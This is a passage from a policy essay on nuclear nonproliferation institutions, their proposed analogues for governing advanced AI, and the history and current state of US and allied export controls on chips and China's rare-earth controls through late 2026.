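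This single case does not prove that international ownership can never work, and historians know the American side of it much better than the Soviet side. But the same obstacle can arise in other periods, because a leading country has little reason to give up its lead first, and its rival has little reason to stop before catching up.

### The bargain of renunciation

For eight years after the war, American law kept nuclear technology secret even from allies. Acton calls this strategy "develop and deny" in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. But by 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs. That December, President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", in which the nuclear powers would contribute fissile material to an international agency for civilian use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became the bank of fissile material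 that Eisenhower described. It promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology, so the world came to rely on the kind of inspection that Acheson's committee had thought hopeless on its own.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned this into a general bargain. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them for the time being, but promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. All parties kept the right to civilian nuclear energy. The treaty now has 191 parties, and any of them can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea did in 2003.

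**How safeguards work.** Safeguards rest on a physical fact: outside a reactor, the amount of uranium or plutonium does not change. Inspectors can therefore audit a plant much as an accountant audits a warehouse:

*Missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock*

In an enrichment plant, for example, the amount of uranium-235 in the feed must equal the total in the product and the waste. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, though critics say a first bomb could need less.

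The difficulty is measuring the material precisely enough. Suppose a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its instruments are uncertain by 1 per cent. The books could be wrong by 80 kilograms, ten times the amount inspectors are trying to detect. Cameras, seals and more frequent checks reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Acton compares safeguards to a burglar alarm because inspectors cannot physically stop a state from taking material, only make it likely that others will find out early.

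An audit also covers only the material that a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each state decides whether to accept it.

**Exporters coordinate their sales conditions, and some hide their designs.** In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use both the reactor and the heavy water peacefully, as Mark Hibbs recounts in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021). The main exporters then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on common conditions for selling nuclear equipment, so that a buyer refused by one country cannot simply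 go to another. Some suppliers also hide how their equipment works. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, supplied centrifuges to French and American enrichment plants as "black boxes" whose design the operators may not learn.

Governments are less careful about their own inventions. According to Acton, American regulators licensed a plant in 2012 that would have enriched uranium with lasers, which might be easier to hide than centrifuges. The regulators left the rest of the government to judge whether this would help other countries build bombs, but it ignored the question. The only known study of the risk by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process came from the company itself, and was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

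### Nine nuclear-armed states instead of twenty-five

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and people often credit the NPT with the difference. Squassoni's collection also cites a less famous US Defense Department forecast, from earlier in 1963, of eight more nuclear powers, for a total of twelve. Today's total is only three lower, although the new nuclear powers emerged much more slowly than the department expected. Five years before the NPT existed, the department had also listed reasons why states might hold back, including cost and the lack of any military need.

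Many states that went without the bomb had such reasons. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons work in the 1970s, and both depended on it for their defence. South Africa dismantled six bombs as the threats around it faded and its political system changed. Most of the treaty's other members never showed any interest in the bomb, so they gave up little by promising not to build it. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty.

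The NPT still gives inspectors a legal right to enter, gives other governments grounds for sanctions, and lets two neighbours hold back together when neither would do so alone. But states with no interest in nuclear weapons sign more readily, which makes the treaty's own effect hard to measure. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Their correction relies on estimates of how willing each state was to join treaties in general, which may miss its private reasons for seeking or forgoing the bomb. Most plausibly, the treaty helped alliances and pressure to work, and would have achieved much less without them.

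The other half of the bargain, help with civilian technology, may have worked against the treaty. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann examined civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Some of these countries may have sought help because they already wanted a bomb. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, because they bring more scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

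Theft did more obvious damage. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Urenco subcontractor in the Netherlands, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them for its bomb programme. Khan's network later sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya, until the United States and Britain exposed the network in 2003 and 2004. According to Acton, the centrifuges in Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all descend from Urenco technology.

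In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp of MIT studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could build a simple 1960s design without controlled materials or foreign help such as Khan's, and could hide it well. If so, states' motives explain most of the restraint since the 1960s, and export controls explain little. But Acton estimates that useful enrichment would cost even a state with stolen designs a few hundred million dollars or more, and three determined governments still thought Urenco's designs were worth acquiring. Stolen designs probably saved them years. Export controls can cause a similar delay, but it helps only if someone uses the time to change the government's mind.

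### Limits between rivals

The third design began with countries that already had thousands of warheads and no intention of giving them up.

| Agreement | Main limit on each side | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | No additional long-range missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites, later one | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
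| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Never came into force, though both sides largely kept to it for some years |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 deployed warheads | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

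The early agreements limited launchers because they were visible to satellites. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile, which the agreements did not prevent. START I limited warheads as well and allowed inspections at the bases. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine.

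Russia said that it would keep to the limits anyway, but without inspections the United States could not be sure that it did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American compliance report that found Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally responded when the treaty ended, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking.

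The main American objection was that the treaty left out China. An American official told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL (2026). China, with a much smaller arsenal, replied that it had no interest in such talks. One difficulty is that if the United States wants at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants at least as many as the United States, both can be satisfied only if China has none. A three-way treaty therefore needs another standard for how many warheads are enough, such as the ability to retaliate.

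### The 2026 review conference and the attacks on Iran

Three months after New START expired, NPT members met in New York for their five-yearly review. States without nuclear weapons wanted the nuclear powers to meet their obligations under the treaty by resuming disarmament talks. The nuclear powers disagreed about almost everything else, but Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that those powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the conference's draft document.

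The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said a line about Iran was a very important reason. The United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran objected to this and to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

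Those attacks are a serious problem for the bargain under which states renounce nuclear weapons. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and Israel began bombing the next day. The United States joined in, and both countries attacked Iran again in February 2026. At the time of the first attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, well beyond what power reactors need. The bombing damaged plants, but it also left inspectors unable to keep measuring that stock. Perry World House (2026) judges that attempts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far.

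The United States sees Iran as evidence that a state can use the right to civilian enrichment to come close to a bomb, while Iran concludes from the attacks by two nuclear-armed states that accepting inspectors brings no protection. Both conclusions can be true, and other governments may decide that hiding a plant is safer than declaring it. The treaty remains in force, however, and no wave of withdrawals followed the conference.

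### An AI version of the agency and the treaty

Nuclear institutions became a common model for governing AI soon after ChatGPT appeared, and in 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested something like an IAEA for superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. A few revive the idea of international ownership. More adapt the bargain in which states give up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. One of these, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", proposes that states regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and deny chips to countries that do not join.

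*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out one of the fuller plans. Governments would first require companies to report their largest training runs and let auditors into big data centres. An International AI Agency would then certify each country's rules. Finally, a Secure Chips Agreement would allow only certified countries to import the most advanced chips. Belfield would start by giving every advanced chip an identity number and a registry entry, and add random audits later.

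Belfield's best argument is that the AI supply chain has few suppliers. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three. In this respect, chips would be easier to control than centrifuge parts. The other parts of the nuclear system would work less well for AI.

| Nuclear mechanism | Proposed AI counterpart | Where the match breaks |
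|---|---|---|
| Accounting for uranium and plutonium | A registry of advanced chips and records of how much they compute | Bombs use up fissile material, but a chip can train one model after another |
| 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the amount to detect | A training run above a set number of operations | The physics of fission stays the same, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed |
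| Inspecting enrichment plants | Auditing data centres | A sample shows how enriched uranium is, but chip activity does not show what a model can do |
| Civilian reactors in return for renouncing the bomb | Chips or access to models in return for accepting rules | A power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, but one AI model can be both the civilian benefit and the danger |
| Five recognised nuclear powers | A few states that may train the largest models | Companies build the models, and others have caught up within months |
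| The Atomic Development Authority | A single international project for the most advanced AI | In 1946 governments owned the main plants, whereas AI belongs to private firms with millions of customers |

The accounting comes closest to working. A cluster's chips can do only so many operations in a year, so auditors could compare that total with the jobs its owner declared. Like plutonium inspectors, they could miss a small share that is still large enough to matter. If they accounted for 99 per cent of the work of a cluster that does 10²⁰ operations a second, the missing 1 per cent would come to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over a year, enough for three training runs at the 10²⁵ limit that some proposals use. There would also be less time to react, because a secretly trained model is ready to use at once, whereas Baruch thought a state that seized a plant might need a year to build a bomb.

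Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on the best AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. In 2024 it was reasonable to expect that this would leave perhaps five to ten companies to regulate. Leading models still need huge clusters, but by December 2026 anyone could download a model about three months behind the best public ones. An agency might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but not for decades as the nuclear system has. The plan's political basis has also weakened, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the US order that required companies to report large training runs.

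The difference in demand may be bigger than any of these technical differences. Most NPT members gave up something they did not want, while members of a similar AI treaty would have to give up, or depend on others for, a technology they expect to raise incomes in every sector. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state can reliably retaliate, which is why two rivals could settle on 1,550 warheads each. Nobody has identified a similar point at which a state would have enough AI.

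Hatz defends the comparison despite such differences, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. That is fair, and one lesson from the nuclear record doesn't depend on the technology. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works that Hatz reviews, contrast the Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as a way to preserve an American lead, with the NPT, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Belfield's plan looks more like the Baruch Plan. It would build on American chip controls, so China would be asked to accept inspections in return for chips that the United States already denies it. An agreement that began with the United States and China as equals would have a better chance, though smaller countries might then object to being left out.

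### What governments have agreed on AI

No existing agreement on AI resembles any of the three nuclear designs. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can inspect or restrict anything. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight.

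The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Including companies makes sense because they hold the information that inspectors would need, but the wording lets each signatory decide when testing is appropriate.

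States have held talks in Geneva since 2014 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia among those opposed, to hold additional consultations in New York. At the beginning of 2026, the negotiators in Geneva had a draft to discuss but no treaty. Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify, because a software update could remove a drone's need for a person's approval before it attacks.

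The Assembly also opened a wider discussion of military AI in December 2024, starting by asking governments for their views. Perry World House thinks an agreement is most promising where AI meets nuclear weapons, because no government wants to defend letting an algorithm decide on a launch. It also argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for rules made now to remain relevant. The review conference in May tested this idea, with discouraging results. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), an early draft referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, but negotiators had dropped those words by the fourth revision. The later text referred only to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, and the conference did not adopt that text either.

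## Denying microelectronics to rivals

Denial means refusing to supply a technology to a rival. Unlike a treaty, it does not need the rival's consent. Governments mostly practise it through export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or knowledge abroad. Western governments have used denial against rivals' electronics industries since the early Cold War.

Denial can work only if the technology passes through a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can withhold it from others. The target must also be unable to make a substitute soon, and the suppliers must act together, as nuclear exporters try to do. If each supplier independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to an embargo, the chance that all of them do so is 73 per cent with three suppliers and 4 per cent with thirty.

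Advanced chips are close to the ideal case for denial because a few companies dominate key steps in their production. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuit patterns. Three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Nvidia, an American firm, designs most AI chips.

### CoCom and the Soviet computer industry

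The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950. It eventually included every NATO country except Iceland, along with Japan and Australia. It had no treaty and could not punish anyone. Members agreed on which exports to control, and each government applied the decision under its own law.

CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods such as computers and machine tools. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government. For sensitive items, that government had to ask the committee for an exception, which any member could veto. For less sensitive items, it could approve the sale itself and notify the other members. Members granted most requests during the détente of the 1970s. Many of these requests came from American companies. After the Soviet Union invaded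 Afghanistan in 1979, Washington refused nearly all exceptions for Soviet buyers.

The Soviet Union responded by copying Western computers and processors. In the late 1960s it chose to base its main computer family on IBM's System/360, first delivered in 1965, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s. Soviet engineers later copied Intel's 8080 and 8086 processors, several years after the originals. The KGB supported this work with a large programme to collect Western technology, which one of its officers, Vladimir Vetrov, exposed to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982. Dealers also bought machines through third countries. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer that a West German dealer had routed through South Africa.

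Copying kept the Soviet Union a generation or so behind, since its engineers could not start until the original was on sale. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller blames this strategy for much of the lag. CoCom's contribution to the lag is harder to measure. Soviet factories had no mass consumer market to pay for better methods, and planners rewarded quantity over quality, so the country would probably have fallen behind even with free trade. But the embargo clearly raised costs. East Germany, which tried to make its own memory chips in the 1980s, spent more than 500 marks on each 256-kilobit chip when the world price was a few marks.

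The most famous breach of the embargo involved machine tools. Between 1982 and 1984 a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, delivered large computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, with controllers from the Norwegian arms firm Kongsberg. The machines could cut quiet submarine propellers, which Soviet tools could not. The export papers described them as a simpler model that the rules allowed. CoCom had no inspectors and learned of the sale only because a former employee of the trading company involved wrote to it at the end of 1985.

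American officials blamed Toshiba's sale of machine tools for quieter Soviet submarines, and in 1987 members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. The claim is doubtful because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines could have had much effect. The American spy John Walker had also been passing naval secrets to Moscow since the late 1960s, and Norwegian investigators found that firms in other CoCom countries had sold similar machines in the 1970s. Toshiba's machines probably sped up a change already under way.

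### From a veto to national discretion

CoCom closed in March 1994 because its members no longer had a common enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each decides what to sell and to whom. They report some of the sales they refuse, but other members may still make those sales.

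Under CoCom, any member could veto a sale, but under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it, any member can veto a new control because changes to the lists need consensus. Russia is a member and has had strong reason to object since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A government that wants to deny chips to a particular country must therefore act alone or persuade the other suppliers one by one.

### The controls of October 2022

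The United States acted alone at first. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making them, as the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. American citizens now needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. The controls also applied to foreign factories. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if its maker used American software or tools, as nearly all makers of advanced chips do.

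To decide which chips count as advanced, the bureau uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each value processed*

Because TPP multiplies speed by the number of bits, a designer can't lower the score by quoting speed at a different precision. Nvidia's H100, for example, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16).

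The 2022 rule applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia designed the H800 with the full TPP of its H100 but a slower connection, which made it legal to sell to China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software to make up for the slow connections.

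In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test. It added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to stop companies getting round the rule by selling many small chips instead of a large one. The same package required licences for Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just below the new threshold of 2,400 and very fast memory, which the rule did not limit. Fast memory is especially useful for running a trained model, because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights.

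| Nvidia chip | TPP (approximate) | Data speed (gigabytes a second) | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Connection: 600 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Connection: 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Memory: 4,000 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | Memory: 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
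| B200 | 36,000 | Memory: 8,000 | Refusal in almost all cases |

Because each threshold was precise, designers knew what they could build without exceeding it. A vaguer rule would have been harder to design around, but companies would not have known which sales were legal.

### Japan, the Netherlands and chip-making tools

American companies lead in several kinds of chip-making equipment, but ASML and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron could have taken some of the orders that US export controls blocked. The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China since 2019. In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed with Washington to restrict more equipment, but the terms were not published. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list in July, and in September the Dutch began to require export licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet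 machines, an older type than EUV.

Chinese factories used the gap between the American and Dutch rules to stock up on machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. Older machines can also make finer chips than they were designed for, by printing each layer in several steps. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC used this method to produce a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023, two generations finer than the 14-nanometre chips at which the American tool controls begin. The nanometre figures are labels for generations of technology, and a lower number means finer circuits. The extra steps make production slower and more expensive, and give more chances for errors.

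In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) imposed controls on more types of equipment and some high-bandwidth memory. It also extended American law to more equipment made abroad, but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries, many of which had similar controls of their own. This arrangement differed considerably from CoCom. The allies kept their own laws, but they knew that Washington might apply American law to their companies if their controls were weaker.

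### Two years of reversals

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the rule put countries into three groups, with a broad exemption for close allies. Most other countries would have faced limits on how many chips they could import. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

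US policy on chip exports to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales. By August it was granting licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

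The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Total shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from it there.

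US permission to sell was not enough to get the chips into China. In February Nvidia received its first licence, for a small number of H200s subject to a 25 per cent duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). By May about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had approval to buy, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that no chips had arrived because Beijing was holding up the trade. Outlook Business' *China Tears Down Its Wall on Nvidia's H200 AI Chips* had earlier reported that China approved the purchases, so either the approval was narrower than it sounded or officials did not carry it out. In November Nvidia still assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in the next quarter, according to a summary of its filing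 in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one. Exporters already needed a licence to send chips to Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them in guidance of 31 May. But a Malaysian firm, for example, could buy the chips for itself and sell computing time to a Chinese developer over the internet.

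The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted remote access to advanced chips from 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provided this service have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to customers.

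"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the limit applies to the combined total of sites that work together as one. About 760 H200s would reach it. Running at full speed, they would need around ten months to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Belfield gives for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The limit therefore covers clusters far smaller than those that train today's leading models.

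The November rule is hard to reconcile with the January one. If American customers had bought a million H200s, the January cap would let China import up to 500,000, about 660 times as many as the November rule lets a foreign data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. One possible defence is that the government can attach conditions to direct sales and collect a duty on them, whereas it learns much less about chips rented through a third country.

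| Transaction | American rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 or weaker chips, sold to users in China | Case-by-case review, with the January conditions |
| Stronger chips, sold to users in China | Presumed refusal |
| Advanced chips for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Presumed refusal |
| Chips for data centres that rent Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Case-by-case review |
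| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, except for American-owned companies that meet reporting rules |
| Exports to companies at least half owned by firms on the US blacklist | Planned restrictions suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The bureau chose the five countries because it thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from them. It also formally rescinded the diffusion rule, although requiring licenses for these countries revives a small part of it. The bureau threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. Malaysia and Brazil had no say in these controls, unlike CoCom's members, who had agreed on theirs in committee.

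### How many chips get through

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Analysts thought Nvidia legally sold about a million H20s to China that year. An H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's processing power, so if the smuggled chips were mostly H100s, 140,000 of them would have had nearly as much processing power as all the H20s sold legally.

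A single case could change these figures. The data-centre company Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of a server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. That is more than twice the middle estimate for 2024, though nobody has shown how many reached China. The $12 billion is about a ninth of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for a single quarter in November, so even a very large diversion can be a small part of the company's business. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked whether officials mishandled the investigation.

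Huawei evaded the controls earlier in the supply chain by using front companies to order from TSMC. CSIS reported that TSMC made more than two million of the main components of Huawei's Ascend AI chips for these companies before it discovered the deception in 2024. Huawei's more powerful Ascend model uses two of these components, so they were enough for about a million chips, minus losses in assembly. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. TSMC's failure to identify its customer may therefore have given Huawei the equivalent of about five years of domestic production at that rate.

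The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded to such cases by requiring factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise in one of a few approved ways. The November 2026 rule removed some of those ways for designers in countries that need a licence.

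### China's controls on rare earths

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the strong magnets of electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. Some carmakers ran short of them within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for several days. In October China announced controls on five more elements and on some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made with American tools. It also planned to review sales of rare earths for making advanced chips case by case.

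The October measures came ten days after Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. After Presidents Xi and Trump met, both governments suspended their new rules for a year. In November 2026 China extended its suspension by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the US suspension to the same date, 10 January 2027.

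The April licensing requirements remain in force. China has also suspended until 27 January 2027 a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. A separate ban on dual-use exports to the American armed forces still applies, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Officials can still refuse dysprosium or terbium for missile magnets, so the truce mainly protects civilian buyers.

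China's threat seems to have worked quickly, since Washington suspended its ownership rule. But the threat did not stop the United States from restricting rented computing power in November, while the truce still held. Rare-earth refining is also much easier to copy than an EUV machine. Other countries gave up refining largely because it is dirty and unprofitable. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

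Japan's earlier experience with rare earths suggests that such substitution is slow. China cut rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010. Japan responded by financing a producer in Australia, recycling more and redesigning products to use less, but over the next decade or so the share of its rare earths bought from China fell only from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent.

### Do chip controls buy time or speed up self-sufficiency?

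Supporters of the American controls can point to China's small share of the world's AI computing power, which is about a tenth. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. The shortage may also matter more as AI development grows. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the cost of the most advanced models is multiplying by two to three and a half each year. Belfield describes a possible training run in 2030 that would need tens of millions of H100-class chips, of which 140,000 smuggled chips would supply around 1 per cent or less.

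Despite the shortage, however, the best Chinese model trails the best public closed models by only about three months. The gap can be larger on hard tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 British and American government testers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to build working attacks on a browser component. It took full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in about 20 on average. But by the autumn, Moonshot's next model had matched the performance of a closed model from June in tests on simulated networks.

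Restricting a country's access to chips can do it great harm even if its best models are nearly as good as its rivals'. A country with a tenth of the world's computing power can use much of it to build one excellent model and still lack the chips to run that model for hundreds of millions of people, or to try as many research ideas as its rivals. Chinese developers also keep the gap small by learning from published research and from the answers that American models give. If most of the harm is to the number of users and experiments, models' test scores will not measure it.

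Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chip makers customers with no alternative, which subsidies never could. Before 2022 a Chinese internet company had little reason to choose Huawei's chips over Nvidia's. DeepSeek has since adapted its V4 model to train and run on Huawei's processors, and Alibaba has put its own AI chips into mass production, according to Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*. Critics warn that once Chinese chips are good enough, the United States will have lost both the sales and its power to restrict China's supply.

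This argument is stronger against controls on chips than against controls on chipmaking tools. Refusing to sell chips gives Chinese makers more customers, but refusing to sell tools limits the number and quality of the chips they can make. Some people who favour selling the H200 therefore want to keep the tool controls, so that China keeps buying American chips and struggles to replace them. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 is a serious problem for that plan, because a government that wants self-sufficiency can close its market to foreign chips.

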